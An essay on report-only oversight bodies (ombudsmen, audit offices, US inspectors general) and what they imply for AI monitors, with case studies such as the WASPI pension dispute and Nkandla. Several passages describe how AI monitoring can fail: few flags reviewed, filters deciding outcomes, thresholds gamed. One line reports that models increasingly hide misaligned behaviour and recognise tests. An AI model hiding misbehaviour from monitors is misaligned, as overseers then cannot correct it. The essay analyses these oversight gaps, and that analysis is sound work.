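# Oversight without enforcement power, and what it means for AI monitors

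## What report-only oversight is and how its effect is measured

Report-only oversight is oversight by watchdogs that may investigate and report but may not order, veto or punish. Most ombudsmen, who take up citizens' complaints against public offices, work this way. So do public auditors, inspectors general (investigators inside government departments), air-crash investigators, and coroners when they warn of a danger that a death has revealed. More than 140 states have an ombudsman, according to the Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), a set of standards from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law. AI companies now use a similar arrangement on their own products, in which one AI system reads what other systems or users do and reports to a person or process with the power to step in.

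A watchdog that can only report can bring about change only through the recipient, meaning the person, office or process that gets the report and has the power to act on it. This makes its influence hard to exert and just as hard to measure.

### The powers of a watchdog

Watchdogs differ in which of seven powers they hold. A report-only body may have any of the first four but none of the last three.

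| Power | What the holder may do | Does a report-only body have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Read records, enter premises, question people | Usually, to varying depth |
| Publication | Put findings before the public | Often |
| Demanding a reply | Make the recipient answer by a deadline | Sometimes |
| Recommending | Propose what the recipient should do | Yes |
| Ordering | Oblige someone to act | No |
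| Vetoing | Block or halt an action | No |
| Punishing | Fine, dismiss or prosecute | No |

A report-only overseer can still have legal power to compel information, including a response to its recommendations. Under the Venice Commission's standards, an ombudsman should have a legally enforceable right to see all relevant documents, including confidential ones, and to enter buildings and interview officials. The ombudsman may address recommendations to any body within the mandate, may compel a response within a reasonable time, and reports publicly to parliament at least once a year. Officials must provide the information and respond, but they may reject the recommendations. An ombudsman should preferably also be able to challenge laws as unconstitutional, though another body rules on the challenge.

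Scholars have disputed whether report-only oversight counts as accountability. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), described accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He agreed that without the possibility of some sanction, the actor is only supplying information in a non-committal way. But he chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because requiring formal sanctions would exclude ombudsmen, who he thought can be very effective at securing redress. The consequences need not come from the watchdog itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste, leading parliament to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency.

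The same table can be used to classify an AI monitor, which is an AI system that reads what another AI system or a user does and flags what looks dangerous or forbidden. It often has wide access, and each flag is a small report. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that publishes guidance on AI, describes real-time monitors as systems that flag anomalies and then either halt execution or escalate to human oversight. A monitor that halts an agent has at least a temporary veto, so only a monitor that escalates, passing the flag to someone with more authority, is report-only. Unless its operator arranges for them, a report-only monitor also lacks the public audience that a well-founded ombudsman has and anyone with a duty to reply, which such an ombudsman has too.

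Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, drew a related distinction between control, which acts before or during an operation to prevent failure, and oversight, which often detects or corrects failures afterwards. Their example of preventive oversight is an anomaly detector that alerts a person, who then intervenes. They conclude that preventive oversight always needs a control as well. If a monitor reads an agent's transcript after the agent has finished, the alert comes too late to prevent that action and can at best limit the damage or stop the next one.

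### From detection to changed behaviour

Six steps must succeed for a watchdog's report to lead to a correction. The watchdog must detect the problem and report it in a form that someone can use. The recipient must receive the report, which includes reading it, and then decide what to do. If nobody decides in time, the default action applies, which in most offices is to carry on as before. A decision to act must lead to action, and that action must change how the watched party behaves, which a memo telling staff to be careful may not do.

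The chain works only if all six links hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each link holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain works about 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). The chain can't work more often than its weakest link holds, so a better detector adds little if nobody reads its output.

In AI monitoring, the share of flags that people review can be very small. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, collected the companies' own figures for monitoring of the AI agents they use internally. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, selected with the help of automated filters and AI-written summaries. That is one flag in 2,000 and, since only one or two transcripts in every thousand are flagged, about one transcript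 in a million or fewer. OpenAI's figures likewise imply that only a tiny share of its agents' coding runs were escalated for review. Fifty may be enough if the filters remove only false alarms (flags on harmless activity), but finding out whether they do requires checking the filters as well as counting flags. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want independent evaluators to check separately whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harm, and whether anyone escalates and reviews the flags properly.

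### How a report can work without force

The simplest case is a recipient who wants to do the right thing but lacks a fact. An airline does not want its aircraft to crash, so it is glad to learn that an investigator has found a cracked part. The report must be correct, clear and early, but the power to enforce it would add little.

A recipient who is unwilling to act on a report already knows about the problem or would rather not know. The report then has to make refusal damaging to the recipient, which it does through public exposure. Bovens counts having to give an account in front of television cameras as a consequence in itself. He cites the former European commissioner Edith Cresson, who was accused of nepotism and whose public image and career fell apart under the publicity. Cresson also had to appear before courts, so her case does not show what publicity can do alone.

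If the recipient is unwilling to act, the report may instead go to a third party with power over it, such as a parliament, court, regulator or board of directors, which can use the watchdog's evidence to compel action.

These routes seem to depend less on the watchdog's own skill than one might hope. *The impact of supreme audit institutions and ombudsmen* (van Acker and Bouckaert, 2019) followed eight Belgian and six Dutch investigations and examined factors such as trust between the parties, the watchdog's perceived expertise, and meetings to discuss the findings. These explained less of the implementation rate than earlier research had suggested. Political factors, including coalition agreements and politicians' wish to save face, explained more. Fourteen cases in two neighbouring countries are limited evidence, but the finding fits the view that others use a report when it suits them.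 That is a problem for any watchdog whose findings stay inside the organisation it monitors. If only a company's own staff can see a flag, it has an effect only when they are willing to act on it, unless some rule requires them to pass it on.

### Formal and real authority

A recipient with every formal power may still not control the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the relevant information.

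In their model a superior has the right to choose among several projects and a subordinate recommends one. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and each pays for the knowledge in effort. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average; α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She accepts, since a blind choice of her own might be disastrous. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

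E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort,

and the subordinate's word settles the matter with probability (1 − E)·e. Take a superior who gets to the bottom of one case in ten, with a subordinate who knows the facts in nine out of ten. She rubber-stamps 81% of the time. If she manages six cases in ten, the figure drops to 36%.

Overload lowers E because each further inquiry is a greater burden when the supervisor has more subordinates. Urgency also lowers E, since she checks less thoroughly when a decision will lose its value sooner. She also checks less when she trusts the subordinate more.

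A watchdog without formal authority can have a great deal of real authority if the recipient of its reports is busy, hurried and broadly on its side. AI monitoring closely fits this description. The people who review flags have formal authority over all 100,000 of them but read only 50, so the filters determine the outcome for the other 99,950. The filters' errors on those flags become company decisions that nobody at the company made.

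The model fits worse where the recipient is itself under investigation. A department accused of mistreating a claimant knows its own files better than the ombudsman does, so it has both the right to decide and the information. Its interests may also conflict directly with the recommendation, whereas the argument for rubber-stamping requires α to be above zero. Such a department will follow the recommendation only if exposure or a third party changes the consequences of refusing.

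### Why compliance rates mislead

Aghion and Tirole noticed a difficulty in testing their theory. Counting how often superiors overrule subordinates does not reliably measure real authority, because subordinates do not make proposals they expect to be refused. The same self-censorship distorts the most convenient measure of a watchdog's effect, the compliance rate, which is the share of its recommendations that recipients adopt.

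"Take up" can mean acceptance, where the recipient says it agrees with a recommendation, or implementation, where it does what the watchdog recommended. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reports both. According to its *Annual Report 2024–25*, audited bodies agreed to more than 96% of its recommendations and implemented more than 80% within 24 months. In an earlier check, ANAO looked at whether four public bodies had followed recommendations they had accepted, and none could prove that it had fully complied with all of them, according to The Mandarin's *Pull agencies in line, auditor-general tells PM&C* (2019).

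Implementation rates also depend on who judges progress and what they count as implemented. Queensland's audit office asked 79 public bodies to assess their own progress. According to figures published by the Queensland Parliament, 43% of recommendations made between 2016–17 and 2023–24 were fully implemented and 52% partially. The implementation rate could accurately be reported as 43% or, if partial implementation counts, 95%.

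Averages also hide the serious cases. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Annual Report* (2025) shows that out of 1,200 recommendations over five years, only 69 that auditees had agreed to, or 6%, were not yet fully in place. About a fifth of those were high priority, and these 14 or so may matter more than a thousand completed recommendations. Old faults can also accumulate. ANAO's *Interim Report Key Financial Controls of Major Entities*, from a separate series, found that 78% of the findings at the 2024–25 interim stage dated from earlier years.

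A recommendation can also be implemented without improving outcomes. The Australian office notes that 22% of the changes to the Commonwealth's procurement rules in 2024 related to its recommendations. This is good evidence that the rules changed, but it doesn't show whether agencies then bought more wisely.

The most serious problem is that the watchdog chooses what to ask for, so high compliance may only mean that it asked for little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) identify this problem in international treaties. Other scholars had observed that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compared this to a school board member finding that orchestras make no more mistakes after a 75% cut in rehearsals, when the orchestras may have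 switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to sign, so a better measure is a treaty's "depth", the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it. In their worked example of a tariff treaty, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation sustains a cut of no more than about 37%.

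Unlike a treaty, which needs the signatures of the states it binds, an auditor can make recommendations without the audited body's consent. But an auditor who wants a good score, or good relations with that body, also has a reason to make recommendations that are easy to follow.

Deterrence can make a count of recommendations or flags understate a watchdog's effect. Abram and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues quote as their opponents, held that a high probability of discovery deters a would-be violator whatever the prospect of sanctions, because it reduces the expected gain. If they are right, some of a watchdog's best work leaves no record, because an official who handles a claim properly in case the ombudsman looks gives the ombudsman nothing to recommend. But a fall in recommendations or flags may equally mean that misconduct has become better hidden. This is a current concern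 with AI systems, since Pistillo and colleagues cite evidence that models are getting better at hiding misaligned behaviour and at recognising tests.

In an invented example, two watchdogs each make 100 recommendations in a year. Watchdog A asks for corrected forms and updated contact lists, while Watchdog B asks for extra night staff and the recall of faulty equipment.

| | Watchdog A | Watchdog B |
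|---|---|---|
| Recommendations implemented | 95 | 50 |
| Of these, changes that would have come anyway | 90 | 5 |
| Changes the watchdog caused | 5 | 45 |
| Harm averted by each change | £1,000 | £100,000 |
| Total harm averted | £5,000 | £4.5 million |

Watchdog A has a higher compliance rate than B, 95% against 50%, but only one nine-hundredth of B's effect. The compliance rate is in the table's first row. B's greater effect comes entirely from the rows below it, which an annual report can't simply count. The second row is the hardest to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the watchdog. The best way to estimate that is to choose at random whom auditors visit and compare the results. A costly request isn't necessarily a good one. If each of B's changes cost £120,000 to make, B would have done £900,000 of net damage at the same 50% compliance rate.

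Suppose that B's director, under pressure over the score, drops the 50 requests that recipients are going to refuse. The compliance rate doubles to 100%, but nobody's conduct improves, and the public no longer learns what the recipients refused to do. The operator of an AI monitor can make the same mistake by judging the monitor on the share of its flags that reviewers uphold. If the operator raises the threshold until only blatant cases trigger a flag, that share will approach 100% while subtler cases go unflagged.

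## Ombudsmen in Europe, Britain and South Africa

An ombudsman's work usually begins with a complaint from someone who thinks a public office has treated them badly and who has no practical remedy in court. Parliament set up the British national scheme in 1967 to investigate complaints that members of parliament passed on. The ombudsman can demand documents and question officials. The office under investigation may answer the allegations, and in practice it also sees a draft of the report so it can correct factual mistakes.

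Ombudsmen look for maladministration, which can be anything from a breach of the law to a minor shortcoming, as Brian Thompson explains in *Submission of Evidence on the Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsperson Bill*. Thompson, a legal scholar at Liverpool, gave this evidence to the Northern Ireland Assembly in 2015. If ombudsmen find maladministration, they ask whether it caused the complainant an injustice. If it did, they recommend a remedy, such as an apology, a payment or a change of procedure, but the public body decides whether to provide it.

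If the body refuses, the British ombudsman can lay a special report before Parliament. A select committee, a small cross-party group of MPs, then questions the ombudsman, the complainants and the minister, and publishes its own view. The committee can't give orders either, and the governing party usually holds most of its seats. Even so, the procedure has mostly worked. Thompson counted seven special reports by 2015. Six had ended in a remedy that satisfied the ombudsman, and the seventh was still unresolved.

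In an early dispute, the ombudsman found maladministration in how the Foreign Office had decided to refuse compensation to former prisoners of the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. Under pressure from MPs, the foreign secretary agreed to pay but still refused to accept the finding in full. Later governments did the same in other disputes. A minister can save face by rejecting the criticism and paying anyway, "out of respect" for the ombudsman's office.

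England's local government ombudsmen have no parliament to back their recommendations. If a council rejects a second report, the most they can do is make the council publish a notice of the ombudsman's recommendations in a local newspaper.

### What the compliance figures count

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints against EU institutions. Institutions complied with 83% of the ombudsman's proposals in 2015, down from 90% in 2014, according to the office's report *Putting it Right* (2016). The 83% represents 108 positive replies to 130 proposals, so it measures whether institutions accepted proposals more directly than whether they carried them out. It excludes another 135 cases that the institutions settled.

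More than half of the 130 proposals were "further remarks", which were suggestions for improvement that implied no fault. Institutions responded satisfactorily to 92% of these. In another 22 "critical remarks", the ombudsman told an institution what it had done wrong, often after it had turned down an earlier proposal. Only nine of these (41%) received a satisfactory response. Without the further remarks, the overall rate of satisfactory responses falls from 83% to about 70%. Institutions accepted advice more readily than blame, and some kept repeating arguments that the ombudsman had already rejected.

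In 2025, EU institutions followed 89% of the solutions that the European Ombudsman proposed during inquiries and 78% of the suggestions it made at the end of inquiries. These figures can't be compared with the earlier 83% because the office changed its categories in 2016. They also don't show how often institutions corrected the problem after a formal finding against them, which was the weak point in 2015.

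British compliance rates are higher still. *When putting things right goes wrong*, an article by Thompson, Richard Kirkham and Trevor Buck, reports that by 2008 the English local government ombudsmen's rate was commonly put at over 99%. Scotland's ombudsman had recorded no unimplemented recommendations. In earlier decades councils had ignored as many as 6% of the English ombudsmen's recommendations, partly because the body meant to support the scheme was made up of local government's own representatives. Parliament abolished that body and introduced the newspaper notices. Compliance did not improve at once, so the notices are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The three scholars credit a slow change of attitude in local government.

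High rates like these don't measure how many people each refusal affects. The refusal in the dispute over women's pensions affected far more people than a thousand corrected housing files would.

### Cooperation and coercion in the Netherlands

The Netherlands offers a rough test of whether an ombudsman would achieve more with the power to give orders. Dutch citizens with a grievance against an agency may be able to go to an administrative court, which issues binding judgments, or to the National Ombudsman, whose reports are not binding. In *Coercion, Cooperation and Control*, Hertogh (2001) used case studies to compare how much the two changed agencies' general rules or practice, beyond the result for the person who had complained, and found that the ombudsman had more effect than the courts.

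Hertogh attributed this to the different styles of control that courts and the ombudsman exercise. Courts are coercive. A judge rules on the legality of one past decision and then has little more to do with the agency, which can comply in full by making that decision again with better reasons. The ombudsman is cooperative and can discuss with officials how a whole procedure works and how to improve it. Officials who take part are more likely to see the result as useful advice than as a defeat.

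Courts and ombudsmen receive different cases, which weakens the comparison. An agency may find it easier to speed up its replies to letters than to give up a policy it has defended in court. The study also can't show what would happen if the Dutch ombudsman kept its working methods and gained binding powers. Its results are hard to reconcile with van Acker and Bouckaert's later finding that, in Belgium and the Netherlands, trust and meetings explained less of the implementation rate than politics did. Perhaps cooperation works well for ordinary improvements, but politics matters more once a recommendation is expensive or embarrassing, which would fit the British record.

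### Should recommendations bind?

Northern Ireland was an exception to the usual British arrangement. A complainant there who was dissatisfied with the remedy could sue certain public bodies, including councils, in the county court. The court would accept the ombudsman's findings unless someone proved them wrong, and it could award damages. In 2015 the Assembly was considering whether to extend this right to all the bodies the ombudsman covered.

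Thompson advised against it. Nobody had brought such a case for almost 30 years, and most of the earlier ones had concerned employment disputes that other British ombudsmen could not handle. Going to court also puts the work and worry on the complainant, who may have gone to an ombudsman to avoid it, whereas a special report requires nothing from the complainant. Since maladministration is often lawful, Thompson thought elected representatives should decide whether a public body had fallen short. He also feared that compulsion might upset a system in which public bodies usually accepted recommendations, sometimes grudgingly.

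There is also a democratic argument against letting an ombudsman make binding recommendations. Recommendations can be expensive, and an ombudsman doesn't have to raise the money or choose what else to cut. Parliament could grant that power, but without clear legislation it is hard to see why an unelected investigator should control a department's budget.

The first argument against non-binding recommendations is that they are unfair, because a body that can reject the result of an investigation into its own conduct is judging its own case. Kirkham, Thompson and Buck pointed out that several private-sector ombudsmen can bind the companies they investigate, with no major drawbacks on record. Some lawyers object to binding powers because ombudsmen hold no public hearing and offer no independent appeal. Kirkham, Thompson and Buck answered that ombudsmen have strong powers of investigation, must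 hear the public body's side, and already face judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public decision was lawful.

They also considered a compromise that would make only the ombudsman's findings binding, not the recommendations. A government would have to accept that it had been at fault but could still refuse to pay. A 2006 ombudsman's report on failed workplace pension schemes found that official leaflets about them were potentially misleading. After the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) rejected the report, four campaigners who had lost pensions tested this compromise in court, in a case known as *Bradley*.

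The Court of Appeal limited the government's freedom to reject the national ombudsman's findings, though it did not make them binding. A minister needs "cogent reasons" for rejecting a finding, which means engaging with the reasoning in the report, and holding a reasonable view of their own is not enough. DWP had done this for one finding and won on that point, but it lost on the leaflets, where it had merely put forward a different analysis. The judges thought that a local council, by contrast, had to ask a court to quash a finding if it wanted to escape it, partly because the local ombudsmen, unlike the national one, had no parliamentary procedure to fall back on.

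Shortly before the ruling, DWP extended its assistance scheme enough for the ombudsman to declare full compliance with her main recommendation. The extension came well over a year after the select committee had backed her. The three scholars thought the litigation had very probably helped change the government's mind.

### The women's state pension age case

The largest recent refusal involved the same department. A 1995 law scheduled women's state pension age to rise from 60 to 65 over ten years from 2010, and a 2011 law sped this up. Many women born in the 1950s said nobody had told them in time. In 2018 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman began to investigate how DWP had communicated the change, but not the change itself.

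The ombudsman found no fault with DWP's communication up to 2004. By then the department had research showing that many women did not know their pension age, but in August 2005 it failed to take proper account of this when deciding what to do next. In November 2006 officials proposed writing to the women directly, but the department did not take the proposal forward for more than a year. Together these failings delayed the letters by 28 months, from December 2006 to April 2009.

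In its final report of March 2024, the ombudsman concluded that the delay had deprived complainants of chances to make informed decisions and weakened their sense of control over their lives and finances, but had not caused direct financial loss. It considered compensation of £1,000 to £2,950 appropriate for each of six sample complainants. It said other women who had suffered injustice should also have a remedy, though some women had already known about the change or could not have acted differently. Paying every woman born in the 1950s at that level would have cost between £3.5 billion and £10.5 billion.

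DWP had already indicated that it would not pay. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman therefore took its report straight to Parliament and asked MPs to arrange a remedy (*DWP failed to adequately communicate changes to Women's State Pension age*). Pensions Age's *Parliament urged to 'hold DWP to account' over women's state pension failings* called this a "rare decision". The Work and Pensions Committee took evidence in May 2024, and its chair then suggested a formula that would pay more to women whose pension age had risen further and who had received less notice. Such a scheme could have used data that the government already held.

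In December 2024 the government accepted the finding of maladministration and apologised, but refused to pay compensation. Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI), a campaign group, applied for judicial review. During the case it emerged that officials had not told ministers what was in a 2007 research report on whether people read letters about their pensions. The government withdrew its decision days before the hearing. Under the settlement it agreed to pay part of WASPI's legal costs and to use its best endeavours to decide again within 12 weeks, according to IFA Magazine's *Victory for WASPI campaigners, as Ministers settle judicial review*.

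The second decision came on 29 January 2026, when Pat McFadden, the new work and pensions secretary, repeated the apology and again refused compensation in a statement to MPs, *Government response to Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's (PHSO) Investigation*. The missing research had, if anything, strengthened the case for refusing. It concerned unsolicited pension forecasts that DWP had posted between 2004 and 2006. Only 30% of people in their forties had read any of theirs, compared with 59% of women in their fifties. The UK Government's *Government's new decision* (2026) used these figures to take about 45% as an indicative midpoint for women born in the 1950s, and reasoned that an earlier letter would have made no difference to most of them.

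The government also argued that a flat payment would mostly go to women who had known about the change, since by 2006, 90% of people aged 45 to 54 knew that women's pension age was rising. A targeted scheme, it said, would have to establish what millions of people knew 20 years ago and whether they would have read a letter and acted on it.

These are serious arguments against paying everyone £1,000 or more, but weaker ones for paying no one. By the government's own midpoint estimate, nearly half of the women would have read an earlier letter. And a woman can know that the pension age is rising without knowing that her own has changed. In 2004, only 43% of the women affected by the 1995 law knew that their pension age was no longer 60, though that figure includes women in their teens and twenties. The government's best argument is that it can't tell who lost out. The committee's formula would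 have avoided testing anyone's memory, but only by paying some women who had lost nothing.

Paula Sussex, the ombudsman, disputed the decision in a letter to another select committee in February 2026. She thought the government had misdescribed the report's findings on the effect of the late letters, and noted that her office "does not have powers to compel the Government" (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman*, 2026).

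Even the part that the government had accepted ran late. In December 2024 DWP promised an action plan for learning from its mistakes. It held workshops with the ombudsman's office in April and June 2025 but then sent no draft. In November it stopped work so that staff could help ministers with the new decision on compensation. In an earlier letter, which Beyond the Vote summarised as *Letter from the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026), Sussex objected that fixing acknowledged failings should not have to wait for the compensation decision. McFadden said in January that the work would resume.

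WASPI has gone back to court. It argues that the government confused general awareness of the change with women's knowledge of their own pension age, and that the government ignored the fact that losing control was itself an injustice. The ombudsman has made submissions defending the report. By 17 August 2026 a judge had not decided whether the case could proceed, according to WASPI's *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman* (2026). Even if WASPI wins, the court can only make the government reconsider. The previous case cost the group £364,506, of which it recovered £180,000, so Thompson had good reason to worry about leaving enforcement to complainants.

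Political pressure has not produced a payment either. *Andy Burnham clarifies stance on Waspi compensation* (Professional Pensions, 2026) reports that Burnham called for "recompense" for the women in June 2026, then said the next day that he accepted the final decision had been made. By August he was prime minister, and on 19 October his government still gave the January decision as its position in a written answer to an MP, *State Retirement Pensions* (UK Parliament, 2026). A day later it put the legal costs of the new case at about £120,000 plus VAT, in *Women against State Pension Inequality* (UK Parliament, 2026).

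Earlier governments had usually given way at some point in this sequence of report, committee and court case. Cost may explain much of the difference. An award to a small group of former prisoners costs little compared with a bill that could run to £10 billion. A government with a secure majority can also withstand criticism from a committee. The duty to give cogent reasons forced ministers to look at evidence they had missed, but ministers can meet that duty by writing a better-argued refusal.

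### South Africa's Public Protector

South Africa has gone further than Britain in making an ombudsman's remedies binding. Its 1996 constitution gives the Public Protector, the national ombudsman, power to investigate state bodies, report, and "take appropriate remedial action". For years it was unclear whether that last power meant more than making recommendations.

The question became urgent over President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla, where the state had paid for building work in the name of security. The Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, reported in *Secure in Comfort* (2014) that the project would cost about 246 million rand and that some features, including a swimming pool, an amphitheatre, a cattle enclosure and a chicken run, had nothing to do with security. As remedial action, she told Zuma to repay a reasonable part of the cost of those features, reprimand the ministers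 responsible, and respond to parliament within 14 days.

Zuma did not pay. In 2015 the police minister, whom Zuma had appointed, produced his own report, which justified the swimming pool as a source of water for fighting fires and concluded that the president owed nothing. The National Assembly, in which Zuma's party had a large majority, adopted that conclusion. In a British-style system the matter might have ended there, because a special report goes no further than a parliament that the government controls.

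In 2014, in a separate dispute over South Africa's state broadcaster, a High Court judge followed the British approach in *Bradley* and held that a public body could reject the Protector's remedial action if it had rational grounds. The Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed in *South African Broadcasting Corporation v Democratic Alliance* (2015) because the Protector's powers came from the constitution.

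The Constitutional Court settled the point in March 2016, in *Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker of the National Assembly*, which opposition parties had brought over Nkandla. The judges held unanimously that remedial action is binding unless a court sets it aside or the Protector has chosen only to recommend. Anyone who thinks the Protector is wrong may ask a court to review the report, but may not ignore it or replace it with a rival investigation. The court also found that Zuma had failed to uphold the constitution and that the Assembly had acted unlawfully in absolving him.

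The ruling put the burden of going to court on the government. A South African president who wants to refuse has to sue, and has to comply if he loses, whereas in Britain a pensioner who wants to contest a government's refusal has to find the money to sue.

It led to a payment within months. The Treasury set Zuma's share at about 7.8 million rand, roughly 3% of the project's estimated cost, and he paid it in September 2016. In her last major report, on the wealthy Gupta family's influence over the government, Madonsela told Zuma to appoint a judicial commission of inquiry and to let the chief justice choose the judge. Zuma challenged this in court, lost in December 2017, and appointed the commission the following month.

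Binding powers also made a bad report more damaging, because a public body can ignore poor advice but has to go to court to overturn a binding instruction. Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, often gave public bodies reason to do so. In 2017 she instructed a parliamentary committee to begin changing the central bank's constitutional mandate, which was well outside an ombudsman's role. The High Court set the instruction aside. In 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld an order that Mkhwebane personally pay 15% of the bank's legal costs in a related challenge, and criticised her honesty in the litigation. Courts overturned several of her other reports, including one on donations to the campaign that made Cyril Ramaphosa leader of the ruling party.

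This is close to what Thompson and the British ombudsmen had feared, that lawyers and judges would take over a process that had depended on persuasion. But it is hard to tell how much was due to the power and how much to the person who held it, since Madonsela's Nkandla report had survived the same scrutiny.

Ramaphosa, by then president, suspended Mkhwebane in June 2022, a day after she sent him questions about a theft of foreign currency from his farm. The High Court found that the timing suggested retaliation, but the Constitutional Court overturned that ruling in July 2023. A parliamentary inquiry into her fitness for office was well advanced by then. It found misconduct and incompetence, and in September 2023 the National Assembly voted 318 to 43 to remove her, well above the two-thirds majority the constitution requires.

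## Inspectors general in the United States

An American inspector general works inside a federal agency and can open an inquiry on their own initiative, unlike ombudsmen, who work outside the bodies they investigate and mostly wait for the public to complain. Congress created the system through the Inspector General Act of 1978, after congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and weaknesses in the units meant to catch it. The Act created 12 inspectors general. By July 2026 there were 70, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The president appoints 35 of them with the Senate's consent, mostly at the large departments, and the heads of the bodies they oversee appoint the other 35.

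### An office inside the agency

In 1978, a Senate committee said that auditors who answer to the manager of the programme they are auditing have an "inherent conflict of interest". To address this, the Inspector General Act set up a separate office for audits and investigations inside each agency. The agency head can't stop the office's inquiries, except in some cases for national security. The inspector general may read the agency's records directly, question people under oath, subpoena documents and hire staff independently. Employees can bring complaints to the office, which must protect their identity.

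Inspectors general mainly conduct audits, inspections and investigations. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs has used all three to examine how long veterans wait for care. One audit covered waiting times across a regional network of hospitals. Inspections are narrower than audits, and one covered care in Alaska. Investigations concern the conduct of individuals, and one examined whether staff at a medical centre in North Carolina had manipulated waiting times to meet their targets.

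Some of these offices employ agents who may carry guns, make arrests and conduct searches, but they can use these powers only to gather evidence and catch individuals. Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and the agency decides whether to discipline its staff or change a programme. The agency must, however, respond to audits with a formal decision on each finding, according to *Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group that campaigns for better government.

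### Reporting to two masters

An inspector general reports both to the head of the agency and to Congress. The agency head can fix a problem quickly, but might hide an embarrassing report if no one else received it. Congress can hold hearings, change the law and cut the agency's budget, but it is slow and knows little about what goes on inside a department. If inspectors general reported only to Congress, officials might also treat them as spies and stop talking to them. Reporting to both gives the agency head the first chance to act, and a good reason to do so, because Congress will also learn of the problem.

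The Inspector General Act requires each inspector general to send the agency head a report twice a year on the office's work, including earlier recommendations that the agency has not carried out. The agency head must pass the report to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not alter the text. Most inspectors general must also post any document that recommends corrective action on their website within three days of sending it to the agency.

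An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it immediately to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. This "seven-day letter" gives the agency head a week to prepare an answer but no power to keep the report from Congress. Few ombudsmen have anything like it, and it would be easy to copy in an organisation where reports tend to be held up by one person.

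Congress can also see attempts to cut an inspector general's budget, because the president's budget must show the amount the inspector general originally requested beside the amount the president proposes. It must also include any warning from the inspector general that the lower amount would seriously hamper the work. The inspectors general of the large departments have their own line in the budget, so the department can't easily spend their money on something else.

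Inspectors general need officials' cooperation to understand a programme, but they also need distance from those officials to criticise it. The Senate committee recognised this tension in 1978 and judged the advantages of the arrangement much greater than the risks. The arrangement also depends on Congress wanting to use what it learns. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026), in *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*, note that both parties in Congress supported inspectors general for decades, and argue that polarisation has since destroyed the cooperation that support depended on.

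### Savings on paper

Inspectors general most often report their own effect in dollars. For fiscal year 2024, their coordinating body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, claimed about $71.1 billion in "monetary accomplishments", as Eichenthal and colleagues report. Slightly over 14,000 people worked in the offices that year, so the claimed total comes to about $5 million per person.

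Much of the money in such totals is money the government might save. The council described an earlier total, more than $25 billion for 2017, as "potential cost savings". Suppose auditors find that a charity can't document how it spent $10 million of a federal grant, and they report that amount as questioned costs. The charity then finds receipts for $6 million, and the department demands the other $4 million back. By then the charity has closed, and the Treasury recovers $500,000. The value credited to the audit could be $10 million, $4 million or $500,000, depending on when it is measured.

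Advice to spend money better is even harder to value. If a department cancels a wasteful purchase on an inspector general's advice but spends the money on another wasteful purchase, the government has saved nothing. Inspectors general must also include in their twice-yearly reports the total potential savings from recommendations that agencies have not yet implemented.

Results of criminal investigations are easier to check, because a conviction is an actual event. In the second half of fiscal 2024, investigators in just four departments' inspector general offices reported 200 arrests, 189 convictions and $155 million saved or recovered, according to the Partnership for Public Service. Nobody knows, though, how many of these people someone else would have caught.

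Critics have long complained that inspectors general count their output and neglect outcomes. The Partnership illustrates the difference with a job-training course, where attendance is an output and the number of people who get and keep a job is an outcome. Some inspectors general do examine outcomes. In 2018 the Department of Labor's inspector general concluded that Job Corps, a federal training programme, couldn't show that it had helped people into meaningful jobs related to their training. But the reports that inspectors general must produce encourage them to focus on dollar totals. They also review one another's offices, and the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has objected that these reviews check whether an office followed professional standards and not whether its work achieved anything.

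The true figure may still be large. Even if only a tenth of the $71.1 billion were real, that would be about $500,000 per employee, well above what an employee costs. But no one can tell from the published total whether a tenth is too high or too low.

### The dismissals of 2025

Presidents have always been able to dismiss the inspectors general they appoint, for any reason. The law only requires them to tell Congress first, and since 2008 they have had to give 30 days' notice. In his first term Donald Trump dismissed inspectors general with little explanation except that he had lost confidence in them, and in 2022 Congress responded by requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons", as the legal news site Law & Crime reports. Joe Biden dismissed the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board under the new rules in 2024. The notice period gives Congress a month to object, ask what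 the inspector general was investigating, or make the dismissal politically damaging.

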